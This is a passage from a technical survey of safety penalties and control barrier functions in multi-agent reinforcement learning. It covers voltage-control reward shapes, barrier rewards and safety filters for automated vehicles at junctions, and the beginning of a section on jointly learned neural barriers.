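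Reactive power also causes losses in the lines. Wang and colleagues show how minimizing these losses conflicts with holding the voltage at exactly 1.0, using a single bus at the end of a line with resistance r and reactance x. The loss is smallest when the inverter supplies exactly the reactive power that local consumers draw. Holding the voltage at 1.0 requires a different amount, which by their approximate formulas multiplies the loss by 1 + (r/x)². With r/x = 2, the loss is five times as large. A team of agents trained to hold 1.0 therefore wastes energy whenever 1.04 would be just as safe.

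All agents share one reward:

reward = − (average of l(v) over all buses) − 0.1 · (average reactive power per inverter)

The function l is the safety term. The reactive power is multiplied by 0.1, so the safety term effectively has a fixed penalty weight of w = 10 relative to the task.

### Three penalties on the voltage

With d = |v − 1| for the distance from the target, the three shapes are:

- absolute: l = d
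- squared: l = d²
- bowl: l = 2d − 0.095 if d is above 0.05, and l = 0.04 − 0.01·N(v) otherwise

N(v) is the density of a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. It makes the bottom of the bowl round, while the sides are straight and steep. The table gives each penalty's value, then its slope, which is the increase in the penalty per unit of extra distance.

| Voltage | Absolute | Squared | Bowl |
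|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 (safe) | 0.02, slope 1 | 0.0004, slope 0.04 | 0.0009, slope 0.08 |
| 1.05 (limit, from inside) | 0.05, slope 1 | 0.0025, slope 0.10 | 0.0048, slope 0.18 |
| 1.06 (unsafe) | 0.06, slope 1 | 0.0036, slope 0.12 | 0.025, slope 2 |
| 1.10 (unsafe) | 0.10, slope 1 | 0.01, slope 0.20 | 0.105, slope 2 |

The absolute penalty has the same slope at 1.02, which is inside the allowed band, as at 1.06, which is outside it. The slope of the squared penalty triples between these two voltages but remains small. Only the bowl's slope jumps at the limit, from 0.18 to 2. Wang and colleagues designed the bowl this way because they expected the absolute shape, which most earlier work had used, to waste reactive power inside the band, and the squared shape to be slow outside it.

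They call all three functions "voltage barrier functions", but these are penalties on the state, with no barrier condition. A barrier function for the same limit would be h = 0.05 − d. With λ = 0.2, a jump from 1.00 to 1.04 breaks the barrier condition, because h falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and the condition allows it to fall only to 0.04. The bowl penalty at 1.04 is only 0.003. A voltage that recovers from 1.08 to 1.07 satisfies the condition, but all three functions still penalize 1.07 because they depend only on the present voltage.

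### What the slope does to learning

In methods such as MADDPG, each policy moves in the direction that raises the critic's predicted return, and a steeper penalty pushes it harder. Suppose, as a simplification, that each update moves a voltage toward the target by 0.005 times the slope. A voltage that starts at 1.10 then reaches the edge of the band in 5 updates with the bowl, 10 with the absolute penalty and 69 with the squared penalty. These differences are smaller in real training, because Wang and colleagues normalise the reward and use an optimiser that rescales the gradients.

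Neither adjustment changes how the safety term compares with the reactive-power term, which determines where a fully trained team stops correcting the voltage. Suppose one inverter controls one bus at a voltage of 1.06, and each unit of reactive power shifts the voltage by 0.2. Each unit lowers the reward by 0.1 and reduces the penalty by 0.2 times the penalty's slope, so the inverter keeps correcting as long as the slope exceeds 0.5.

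- With the absolute penalty the slope is always 1, and the inverter corrects all the way to 1.00.
- With the squared penalty the slope is 0.12, and the inverter does nothing. The voltage stays unsafe.
- With the bowl the slope is 2 outside the band and at most 0.18 inside, so the inverter stops at 1.05.

The bowl gives the safe result with the least reactive power here, but it leaves no margin, so the next passing cloud or switched-off machine can push the voltage over the limit. The squared penalty fails because its weight is too low relative to the reactive-power term. If the weight on reactive power were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the inverter would correct the voltage until the penalty's slope fell to 0.05. For the squared penalty, this happens at 1.025, well inside the band. The benchmark uses the factor 0.1 for every shape, so its results reflect differences in effective weight as well as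 in shape.

The shape also affects how a team spreads voltage deviation across buses, because the reward uses an average. Suppose one pair of buses is at 1.04 and 1.04, which is safe, and another is at 1.06 and 1.02, which is not. The absolute penalties total 0.08 for either pair, so the team has no reason to prefer the safe one. The squared total is a quarter higher for the unsafe pair (0.0040 against 0.0032), and the bowl total is roughly four times as high (0.026 against 0.006).

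### Results in 2021

Wang and colleagues used three networks, with 33, 141 and 322 buses and 6, 22 and 38 agents respectively. Demand data came from three years of Portuguese consumption records, and solar data came from a Belgian grid operator. They trained seven algorithms with each penalty shape, using five random seeds for every combination. The main safety measure is the controllable rate, the share of time steps in which every bus's voltage is inside the band. Average power loss measures how well the team does its task.

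The table shows medians across the seven algorithms' final test results. Each cell gives the controllable rate, then the power loss. Power losses are comparable only within a row. Droop control is a standard non-learning rule in which each inverter responds in proportion to its own voltage deviation.

| Network | No control | Absolute | Squared | Bowl | Droop control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 70.6%, 0.069 | 90.3%, 0.071 | 75.0%, 0.071 | 85.4%, 0.077 | 100%, 0.082 |
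| 141 buses | 37.9%, 0.956 | 77.3%, 1.525 | 67.1%, 1.350 | 75.0%, 1.450 | 100%, 1.519 |
| 322 buses | 32.1%, 0.038 | 40.0%, 0.102 | 51.1%, 0.081 | 43.2%, 0.098 | 99.4%, 0.061 |

On the two smaller networks, the controllable rates follow the same order as in the one-inverter example. The absolute penalty keeps the voltage safe most often, the bowl is close behind, and the squared penalty is far lower. On the 141-bus network, losses are also highest with the absolute penalty and lowest with the squared penalty, so the squared penalty reduces losses but keeps the voltage safe less often. Wang and colleagues recommend the absolute shape for the 33-bus network, the bowl for the 141-bus network and the squared shape for the 322-bus network.

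The strongest evidence for the bowl comes from MADDPG on the 141-bus network, where it lowers the loss by 11% compared with the absolute penalty, while the controllable rate falls only from 92.3% to 91.6%. But the same change of shape lowers the controllable rate of MATD3, a closely related algorithm, from 94.1% to 81.3%. The choice hardly matters for IPPO and MAPPO, since their controllable rates vary by less than seven percentage points between shapes on any network. The final tests covered only ten episodes per algorithm, so small differences are weak evidence.

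The recommendation for the largest network depends most on how one summarises the algorithms:

| 322 buses, controllable rate | Absolute | Squared | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 77.7% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| MATD3 | 64.8% | 71.1% | 68.1% |
| COMA | 56.6% | 51.1% | 43.2% |
| IDDPG | 36.7% | 65.9% | 40.9% |
| SQDDPG | 29.6% | 44.0% | 40.6% |

The squared penalty has the best median result, but MADDPG with the absolute penalty has the best single result. An operator would install the best algorithm rather than the median one, and would then have to decide whether ten more points of safety justify raising the loss from 0.053 to 0.070.

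Wang and colleagues suggest that gentler slopes make it easier for many agents to adapt to one another. The voltage errors on the 322-bus network give this some support. Without control, 15.6% of voltages are too low and 2.5% too high. IDDPG with the absolute penalty cuts the low ones to 1.5% but raises the high ones to 4.6%, so the agents collectively overcorrect. This can happen when a voltage is at 0.98 and ten inverters can each raise it by 0.01. Two would be enough to reach the target, but if all ten respond, the voltage ends at 1.08. With the squared penalty, the slope at 0.98 is 25 times smaller, and IDDPG leaves only 2.7% of voltages too high.

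MADDPG differs from IDDPG mainly in its central critic. On the 322-bus network, MADDPG's controllable rate is 41 points higher than IDDPG's with the absolute penalty, but only about one point higher with the squared penalty. On the 141-bus network, the advantage is about 20 points with either shape, so a steeper penalty slope does not consistently make coordination more important. The larger network also mixes several voltage levels, so the number of agents may not explain why the results differ between the networks.

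None of the learned controllers matched droop control on safety in any of the three networks, though some had lower power losses. In one winter test on the 322-bus network, the voltages were safe without any control, but a MADDPG team trained with the squared penalty pulled the voltage at one bus down toward the lower limit and increased power losses. Wang and colleagues could not explain this behaviour. The squared penalty does little to discourage it, since the penalty for a voltage of 0.96 is only 0.0016.

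The results also cover only deployment risk, because the learning curves come from separate tests during training and do not count the violations that occurred while the agents explored. Wang and colleagues limited the range of the agents' actions by hand. If a team still exceeded the network's loading capacity, the simulator ended the episode, returned to the previous state and gave a reward of −200. This separate penalty for the worst accidents applied whichever shape the team trained with, and it was more than 3,000 times the absolute penalty for having every bus at 1.06.

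### Later work on voltage control

The choice of penalty shape remained unsettled after 2021. *Stabilizing Voltage in Power Distribution Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Transformer* (2022) repeated its main experiments with each of the three penalties. The benchmark's public code, *MAPDN*, now includes five. One addition is the Courant–Beltrami penalty, which in its textbook form is zero inside the voltage band and equal to the squared excess outside it. At a voltage of 1.06, the penalty is 0.0001 and its slope is 0.02.

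A penalty that is zero throughout the allowed voltage band doesn't encourage agents to waste reactive power on safe voltages, but it also gives them no feedback until a voltage leaves the band. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025) describes this problem in a system that controls household energy storage. Moderate actions rarely cause a violation under normal conditions, so the agents get little guidance, whether the penalty jumps at the limit or rises gradually from it.

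Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, replaced the fixed penalty weight with a multiplier, so a shape is no longer at a disadvantage merely because its values are small. They then compared three cost shapes on the same three networks. The yes/no cost is 1 if any bus is outside the band. The stepped cost is 0.5 if at least 90% of buses are inside the band and 1 if fewer are. The third cost is the average absolute deviation.

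The yes/no cost achieved a controllable rate of 100% on the 33-bus network but failed on the larger networks, where some bus is nearly always outside the voltage limits early in training, so nearly every action gets the same cost. The stepped cost did best overall. The absolute deviation did poorly on the 141-bus network but nearly as well as the stepped cost on the 322-bus network. Qu and colleagues explain that it doesn't mark the limit clearly but still gives information when the agents almost never satisfy the constraint completely.

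The stepped cost succeeds even though its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, because the policy follows the critic's prediction rather than the cost formula. If a small change in an action makes it less likely that a tenth of the buses leave the band, the expected cost falls gradually, and the critic can learn that slope from many noisy trials.

With the stepped cost and the multiplier, Qu and colleagues report controllable rates of about 100%, 100% and 90%, compared with 92%, 90% and 75% for MADDPG with a fixed weight. Their method also adds a network that estimates the immediate cost, so the gain does not come from the shape of the penalty alone. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Layer* (Shi, Feng and colleagues, 2023) corrects unsafe actions and adds a penalty on the corrections. Qu and colleagues quote rates of 95%, 95% and 85% for that method.

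The same networks are still used, for example in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *KAN-Enhanced Graph Learning for Active Voltage Control in Dynamic Power Systems* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines two penalty shapes on the 33- and 141-bus networks, including versions in which power lines change during an episode. Its reward penalizes the squared voltage deviation and adds a large penalty if any voltage leaves the band. The squared term rewards smaller deviations even when all voltages are safe, and the extra penalty keeps a violation at a single bus from being diluted in an average over 141 buses.

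*Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026) uses a variant of MAPPO to train charging stations for electric cars rather than solar inverters. Compared with the baselines, this method reduced voltage violations by about 45%, unmet charging demand by up to 35%, and daily energy costs by up to 10.7%. The danger in this task is mostly low voltage, and under the baselines the voltage at the far end of the network often fell below 0.95 per unit.

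*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Jianhong Wang from the 2021 benchmark, keeps safety out of the reward. In its task on the 141-bus network, twelve batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads share a reward for low network losses. The simulator records violations of voltage, line and device limits as three separate costs, which researchers can choose how to use in training.

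The simulator's speed also makes the missing comparison practical. The 2021 study used 315 training runs to cover its combinations of penalty shape, algorithm, network and seed, and each run took 2.5 to 4 hours. Pan and colleagues complete ten million steps of their 141-bus task in 79 seconds on one GPU, compared with about 17 hours when a CPU simulates the network. At 79 seconds per run, testing three penalty shapes at ten weights each, with five seeds per weight, would take a little over three hours.

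## Barrier rewards for automated vehicles at junctions

The voltage penalties depend only on the present state. A penalty built from a barrier condition compares two successive states, so it can respond to the action between them. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) presents such a penalty for automated cars at a road junction. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) then tested a barrier that looks further ahead, and found that a one-step barrier reward like the one in the earlier paper did little better than a heuristic.

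### The joint action in the barrier condition

Xu and Alrifaee simulate model cars with a wheelbase of 16 cm and a top speed of 1 m/s at a four-way junction with several lanes. Each car follows a given route and receives the other cars' states by communication. Every 0.1 s it chooses a steering rate and an acceleration of up to 5 m/s² in either direction. A car that hits another car or the edge of the road starts again from a random entry. The cars are trained using PPO, a policy-gradient method, with a central critic. Each car has its own reward, whereas the StarCraft units and the inverters shared a single reward.

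For two cars, the barrier h is the gap between them, measured between circles that cover each car. Two further barriers measure the gap to the left and right edges of the road. The method predicts how the joint action will change h over one step and computes

ψ = (predicted change in h) + α(h)

With α(h) = λ·h, and apart from a small correction for the approximation, ψ equals h(next) − (1 − λ)·h(now). It is negative when the joint action breaks the barrier condition. Instead of filtering such an action, Xu and Alrifaee let the cars execute it and turn the violation into a penalty between 0 and 1:

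penalty = min( max(−ψ, 0) / ψ_max , 1 )

The threshold ψ_max is the violation at which the penalty stops growing. The reward of one car is

reward = 0.1 · progress − ⅓ · (average penalty over all other cars + left-edge penalty + right-edge penalty)

where progress is at most 1, for driving along the route at top speed. The reward contains no separate deduction for a collision.

The two baselines keep the progress term and change the safety term. In the distance baseline, the penalty rises linearly from 0 at a threshold distance to 1 at contact. The other baseline uses the time to collision, the time until two cars would hit each other if both kept their current velocity. It still uses distance for the road edges.

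The three penalties can differ a lot for the same traffic. Suppose two cars drive 0.1 m apart in the same direction at the same speed. With a threshold of 0.2 m, the distance penalty is 0.5 even though the gap is not shrinking. The other two penalties are zero. Now suppose two cars are 0.5 m apart and each drives towards the other at 1 m/s. The distance penalty is zero, but the time to collision is 0.25 s, so the time-to-collision penalty is 0.875 with a threshold of 2 s. With λ = 0.2, the barrier condition allows the gap to shrink by 0.1 m in this step. The gap will shrink by 0.2 m, so the barrier penalty is 0.5 with ψ_max = 0.2. If both cars brake fully, the gap shrinks by only 0.15 m and the barrier penalty halves in the same step. The other two penalties depend on the current state, so they can fall only after braking has changed it.

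### Results with the model cars

Xu and Alrifaee trained policies with a range of settings for each reward and scored each policy over 60 simulated seconds. The score adds 1 for every car that reaches its exit, subtracts 1 for every collision, and deducts a little for harsh acceleration and jerk. The last column shows how strongly a barrier filter would have corrected the best-scoring policy.

| Reward | Settings tested | Mean score | Standard deviation across settings | Best score | Filter correction |
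|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | ψ_max from 0.04 to 0.20 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3% |
| Time to collision | 2 to 6 s; road edge 3 to 20 mm | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9% |
| Distance | 0.02 to 0.3 m; road edge 3 to 20 mm | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The barrier reward works with every threshold tested, while many baseline settings give negative scores. This is the main argument for using the barrier reward when a designer cannot do much tuning. Its advantage over a well-tuned time-to-collision reward is much smaller. The difference of 0.8 is less than one extra car through the junction per minute, and smoother driving could account for part of it.

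The comparison of sensitivity also depends on the ranges tested. The barrier threshold has a natural scale, because two cars at top speed can close a gap by at most 0.2 m per step, and the tested range ends there. The baselines' distance thresholds for other cars vary by a factor of 15. Each baseline also has a second threshold, for the road edge, and performed best at the smallest value tested, 3 mm. Some of the baselines' bad scores may therefore come from a poor road-edge penalty. The best barrier threshold, 0.20, was also at the end of its range.

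The filter measure favours the barrier reward, because training penalised the same violations that the filter would correct. The score combines safety and task success, so ten exits with one collision count as much as nine exits with none. Xu and Alrifaee report the average reward during training but no collision counts, so the study gives no measure of how risky training was.

### One dangerous pair among many safe ones

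The penalty is averaged over all other cars, so the deduction for a single dangerous pair shrinks as traffic grows. If a car violates the condition with one neighbour badly enough for a penalty of 1, and all its other pairs are safe, the deduction is 1/(3·(N − 1)) for N cars.

| Cars at the junction | Deduction for one maximal pair violation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.111 |
| 5 | 0.083 |
| 12 | 0.030 |
| 16 | 0.022 |

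A car earns up to 0.1 per step for progress, so with five or more cars, the penalty for a maximal violation with another car is smaller than the reward for driving at top speed. With 16 cars, the penalty equals the reward lost by slowing down by 22% of top speed for one step. The penalty for a violation at the road edge is 0.333 regardless of traffic, which is 15 times the penalty for one with another car when there are 16 cars. A car squeezed between a kerb and a neighbour therefore has a strong incentive to move toward the neighbour.

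Xu and Alrifaee do not state how many cars they simulated. The figure of 16 comes from the roundabout in the later study, which also used 12 cars at an intersection. The dilution would hardly matter with four cars, so its effect on the published results is uncertain. But reusing the reward in denser traffic requires raising the weight of the vehicle term or lowering the weight on progress.

In the later study, Xu and colleagues changed the rule to penalize each car for its worst violation with another car, its worst on the left edge and its worst on the right edge. Each penalty can reach 1, and the reward adds the three without dividing by three. One maximal violation with another car therefore lowers the reward by 1 per step, however dense the traffic. But when a car endangers two neighbours at once, giving more room to the one in less danger does not improve its reward, as it would if the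 penalty were averaged over neighbours.

### How the barrier reward changes the best policy

A designer who adds a safety reward may want to know whether it only speeds up learning or also changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, settled this for a family of added rewards. They take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to the reward at every step. Over a whole run the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

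[γΦ₁ − Φ₀] + γ·[γΦ₂ − Φ₁] + γ²·[γΦ₃ − Φ₂] + … = −Φ₀

As long as Φ stays bounded, only the starting state's potential remains. It is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. Other added rewards can change the best policy unless the problem has special structure.

Consider the barrier reward without clipping, h(next) − (1 − λ)·h, where h is the present value. It splits into two parts:

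h(next) − (1 − λ)·h = (1/γ)·[γ·h(next) − h] + (1/γ − 1 + λ)·h

The bracketed part is potential-based shaping with Φ = h/γ and leaves the best policy unchanged. The remaining part rewards the car at every step in proportion to its distance from others. With the later study's settings, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.2, the factor multiplying this distance is 0.21, so a car receives 2.1 per step for staying 10 m from its neighbour and 0.42 for staying 2 m away. Almost all of the factor comes from λ, so raising λ to permit a faster approach also increases the reward for staying away.

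Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out that the invariance result of Ng and colleagues concerns a single agent. In a team, the shaping terms still cancel whatever the other cars do, so one car's best response to partners with fixed policies does not change. But a team can have several stable arrangements, such as different crossing orders, and shaping may affect which one it learns.

Clipping changes the objective again. If the gap between two cars goes from 1.0 m to 0.6 m and back, with λ = 0.2, the approach gives 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the retreat gives 1.0 − 0.48 = +0.52, so the unclipped reward totals 0.32. The clipped reward keeps the −0.2 and drops the +0.52, so a car earns nothing for keeping its distance and cannot recover a penalty by retreating. This prevents a known failure of shaping, in which a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving toward its goal learned to ride in loops. However,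 the penalty also has an upper limit, ψ_max. If ψ_max = 0.04, violations of 0.04 m and 0.20 m receive the same penalty, so a car in serious danger has no immediate incentive to halve its violation.

If the task reward alone favours dangerous driving, a safety term has to change the best policy. The model cars receive no penalty for a crash itself, so with a pure shaping term the best policy would still be the one that makes the most progress, whatever its crash rate. The clipped penalty changes the best policy, so its weight relative to progress matters, and averaging over pairs lowers that weight.

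### When a one-step condition warns too late

Xu and colleagues moved from model cars to full-sized ones, which can drive at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and brake at 6 m/s². At this speed, a car covers 1.39 m in a 0.1 s step and needs about 16 m to stop. Suppose λ = 0.2 and the car is approaching a stationary one. The one-step condition lets the gap shrink by up to a fifth per step, so it permits full speed until the gap is about 6.9 m, which is too short for the car to stop in.

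Braking late would not satisfy the condition either. At the limit, the gap shrinks by the fraction λ in each step, so the speed must shrink by the same fraction, which requires a deceleration of λ·v/Δt. For the full-sized car, this is 28 m/s², more than four times what its brakes can deliver. The gap between two cars is therefore a candidate barrier but not a valid one.

The braking formula of Cai and colleagues suits two agents on a line, but cars on a curved road also turn and have corners. Xu and colleagues simulate the braking instead. At each step a computer predicts what would happen if every car braked as hard as it could until it stood still, while steering along the centre of its lane. The new barrier B is the smallest gap that would occur during this manoeuvre, and the condition becomes

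B(next) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(now)

Full braking always satisfies this condition if B is zero or positive:

1. If all cars start to brake now, no gap will fall below B(now) before they stand still.
2. After one step of braking, the rest of the manoeuvre is still the one already predicted, so B(next) is at least B(now), and hence at least (1 − λ)·B(now).
3. If the cars choose other actions that satisfy the condition, B(next) is still zero or positive, and full braking remains available in the next step.

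B is therefore a valid barrier, and full braking satisfies the conditions for all neighbours and both road edges at once. The proof assumes that the cars move exactly as the model predicts, start in a state from which braking is still safe, cooperate, and share their states and routes without delay. It covers the moments when the controller acts, every 0.1 s.

*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) explains the older, general method, which defines a safe set by simulating a fixed emergency manoeuvre. Earlier versions simulate the manoeuvre for a fixed time and require it to end in a separate set of states known to be safe. Xu and colleagues avoid needing that set by simulating until every car has stopped, since a stationary car with enough clearance is safe.

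The table shows the penalty each barrier would give in pre-training as the full-sized car approaches the stationary one at a constant 50 km/h. Both versions divide the violation by 2.78 m, the most the gap between two cars can shrink in one step.

| Gap | One-step penalty | B | Look-ahead penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0 | 13.9 m | 0 |
| 20 m | 0 | 3.9 m | 0.22 |
| 10 m | 0 | −6.1 m | 1 |
| 5 m | 0.14 | −11.1 m | 1 |

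The look-ahead penalty begins at about 23 m, when the car can still stop comfortably. Xu and colleagues also tightened the rule for negative values of B. The standard condition would accept a rise in B from −5 m to −4 m, even though a crash would still be unavoidable. Their penalty falls as B rises, but continues until braking can keep the cars safe again.

The current action also affects the look-ahead barrier much more than the one-step condition. Compared with holding 50 km/h for one more step, full braking changes the predicted gap in the one-step condition by 0.06 m and the next value of B by 1.39 m, about 23 times as much. The car needs 23 steps to stop, and the look-ahead barrier includes the action's effect over the whole stop.

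### Pre-training with three rewards

Xu and colleagues compared a time-to-collision reward, a one-step barrier reward and the look-ahead reward on maps of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, Germany. They used MAPPO to train ten policies per reward, five on each map. All policies had the same task reward, which rewarded progress and reaching the exit and penalised collisions and deadlocks. They then ran each policy without a filter on its training map and on the other map. Throughput is the number of cars that reach their exit per second.

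| Reward | Collisions per km, own map | Throughput, own map | Collisions per km, unseen map | Throughput, unseen map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.08 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.03 | 1.61 | 0.80 |
| Look-ahead barrier | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

On a familiar map, the look-ahead reward lowers the collision rate by more than 90% compared with either alternative, with almost the same throughput. On an unfamiliar map, the rate rises to 0.59 per km, twelve times the rate on the familiar map but still less than half that of either alternative. The policy's safe driving therefore carries over only partly to new roads.

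The study also counts collisions during training. With the look-ahead reward, collisions fall steeply in the first 80 of 500 iterations. By the end of training, the cars still collide 0.38 to 0.64 times per km on the two maps, compared with 1.12 to 1.41 for the other rewards. The finished policies collide far less often because they no longer vary their actions at random. They drive almost without collisions, but would crash about ten times as often if they kept exploring.

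During training, the look-ahead reward slows cars to 38–40% of the speed limit, compared with 47–51% for the others. Throughput barely falls, because more of the slower cars reach an exit without crashing.

### Why the one-step reward lost its advantage

Xu and colleagues write that the one-step reward "hardly improves" on the time-to-collision heuristic, and the figures support this. On the familiar maps the two differ by 0.15 collisions per km, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.12, so the difference could be due to chance. On the unseen map the one-step reward does worse than the heuristic. Yet two of the same researchers had reported a clear advantage for a one-step barrier reward with the model cars.

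The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In the model-car study, the barrier reward had a large advantage when results were averaged over many settings, but a well-tuned time-to-collision reward performed nearly as well. The later study compares only one version of each reward and does not repeat the sensitivity test, so the claim that a barrier reward needs less tuning may still be true.

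The size of the cars probably explains more. A model car at 1 m/s stops within 0.1 m, in two steps. With λ = 0.2, the one-step condition requires it to brake at 2 m/s², which is within its limit of 5 m/s². By the same formula, it can meet the condition for any λ up to 0.5. Looking one step ahead is therefore nearly as good as looking ahead to a standstill for model cars, but not for full-sized cars, which would have to brake harder than they can to meet the condition.

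Dilution cannot explain the poor result in the later study, because its one-step reward also penalizes each car for its worst violation. That reward also differs from the model-car reward by using the cars' exact rectangular shape and adding a separate collision penalty. The later study therefore shows that a one-step barrier is a weak training signal for full-sized cars, but it did not test the original model-car reward.

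The two rewards also differ in the size of their penalties. If a car drives into a stationary one at a constant 50 km/h, the undiscounted one-step penalties before the impact total about 1, while the look-ahead penalties total about 11. The later study uses the same scaling for both rewards, so the look-ahead reward puts far more weight on safety, which is consistent with the lower speeds in training. A value estimate can link a late penalty to the earlier decisions that caused it, so a one-step reward with ten times the weight might have taught the cars to brake earlier, but Xu and colleagues do not report testing this.

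### The same barriers as filters

A filter has no penalty weight, so comparing filters isolates the effect of looking ahead. Xu and colleagues took the ten time-to-collision policies after only 100 training iterations, when they still crashed often, and ran them with eleven filters. They tested each filter in 60 one-minute runs on familiar and unfamiliar maps. A run loses the guarantee if at any step full braking would no longer keep the cars safe. The one-step filters have no such guarantee. Fallbacks are the number of times per 1,000 decisions that a filter switched a car to full braking.

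| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lose the guarantee | Fallbacks | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step, lanes as limits on sideways offset | 1.22 | 60 | – | 0.75 |
| One-step, exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| One-step, cars as disks | 0.47 | 60 | – | 1.04 |
| One-step, smoothed distance between polygons | 0.38 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| One-step, distance between convex shapes | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
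| Emergency manoeuvre over a fixed time | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Look-ahead, equal split between two cars | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Shielding: full braking whenever an action is unsafe | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Look-ahead, one central filter | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| Look-ahead, approximate car shapes | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 1.20 |
| Look-ahead, exact shapes, separate filters | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Cars collided under all five one-step filters, and every collision came after a step in which no permitted action satisfied the conditions. The filter with exact shapes and a one-step condition still had 0.61 collisions per km, while the filter with approximate shapes and a look-ahead condition had none. Looking ahead therefore matters more than precise geometry. The look-ahead filter prevented all collisions with λ at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so the choice of λ has little effect on safety. Only λ = 0.1 reduced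 throughput, to 1.02.

The filter that Xu and colleagues recommend runs separately in each car. Every car broadcasts its state and route once per step, so two neighbours can each calculate how far their common margin may shrink. A fixed rule splits this amount between them, giving the larger share to the car approaching the other. The robots facing each other in the corridor would get equal shares of 0.10 m, as the central filter also allowed. Neither robot would need to predict the other's action.

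The division has to account for the cars' shapes. With the equal split from earlier work, each car checks its own new path against the other car's braking path. This does not bound the gap when both cars leave their braking paths in the same step, and 4 of the 60 runs lost the guarantee. Xu and colleagues fix a common direction between the two braking paths and limit how far each car may move along it. The limits then add up correctly, but they rule out some safe combinations in which one car uses more than its share and the other less.

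A central filter was as safe as the separate filters and had the same throughput, but it switched cars to full braking more than twice as often, because a failed check made both cars of a pair brake. It also needed 81 ms per step, compared with 13 ms for the separate filters. In a further test on the roundabout, the central filter took longer than the 100 ms between decisions once there were 20 cars.

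### Fine-tuning behind the filter

A policy that crashes on a new map could improve by training there, but on a real road the crashes would be unacceptable. Xu and colleagues therefore put the filter inside the training loop. The policy proposes an action, the car executes the filtered version, and the algorithm learns from the proposed action. The filter hides the consequences of bad proposals, which also affects the value estimates, so the cars pay an intervention penalty for every correction:

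penalty = 3 · ( |change in next speed| / top speed + |change in next steering angle| / largest steering angle )

If a car at 40 km/h proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s² and the filter makes it brake at 6 m/s², its next speed is 0.9 m/s lower than proposed. That is 6.5% of the top speed, so the penalty is about 0.19. The car can avoid the penalty by proposing an action that the filter leaves unchanged.

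The researchers fine-tuned the ten unsafe policies on both maps for 100 iterations. Before fine-tuning, these policies had 0.89 collisions per km without a filter. In the filter comparison, the same policies had 1.39 collisions per km, but those runs lasted one minute instead of eight.

| Fine-tuning method | Collisions per km during fine-tuning | Collisions per km afterwards, without a filter |
|---|---|---|
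| No filter, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| No filter, look-ahead reward | 0.96 | about as low as with the look-ahead filter |
| One-step filter, distance between convex shapes | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Emergency manoeuvre over a fixed time | 0 | 0.07 |
| Shielding | 0 | 0.04 |
| Look-ahead filter | 0 | 0.04 |

The look-ahead reward and the look-ahead filter lead to similarly safe policies, but with the reward alone the cars crash almost once per kilometre while they learn. Training with the filter avoids these crashes, and the resulting policy remains fairly safe when the filter is removed. Most of the improvement comes within 40 iterations. Throughput without the filter rises from 0.86 to 1.02, so the cars do not become safer by standing still. Fine-tuning also reduces the share of actions that the filter changes from 13.7% to 6.1%.

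According to Xu and colleagues, the intervention penalty lets the policy learn from the filter's corrections. They do not report fine-tuning with a filter but without the penalty, so the penalty's share of the improvement is unknown. Shielding did equally well on both collision measures, even though it replaces unsafe actions with full braking instead of correcting them slightly.

### The roundabout with recorded traffic

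In a final test, Xu and colleagues replaced 1,264 human-driven vehicles in drone recordings of the Aachen roundabout with simulated ones that started at the same times and places. Over 115 km, the fine-tuned policies with the look-ahead filter had no collisions and cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 s. Of the simulated vehicles, 2.0% stopped before entering the roundabout, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers.

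About 90% of the time saved came before the cars merged into the ring, because they accepted much smaller gaps than human drivers. A human driver had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car that was 3.9 s away, while the policies had the same chance at 1.4 s. The filter contains no right-of-way rule, so a car may enter whenever the prediction shows that everyone can still brake safely, even if a circulating car then has to slow down. In one scenario, the circulating car braked from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let another in.

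Such an entry is safe only if the circulating car runs the same filter and has broadcast its route. The recordings contain no pedestrians or cyclists, and every vehicle in the simulation cooperates. The ride was also rougher, with about four times the human drivers' median jerk, because neither the reward nor the filter penalises jerk.

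## Barriers learned together with the team's policy

Xu and colleagues could compute a look-ahead barrier because they knew how a car brakes and could simulate it. Robots that push a box together may have no usable model and no emergency manoeuvre that is sure to work. In that case, a neural network can learn the barrier from the team's runs while the team learns its task.

### A joint loss for controller and barrier

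Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, describe their method as the first to train policies and barriers jointly for several agents. Each agent has a policy network and a barrier network h. Both receive the agent's own state and the states of the neighbours it observes. The loss adds up three kinds of error:

- in starting states, which have to be safe: max(0, γ − h)
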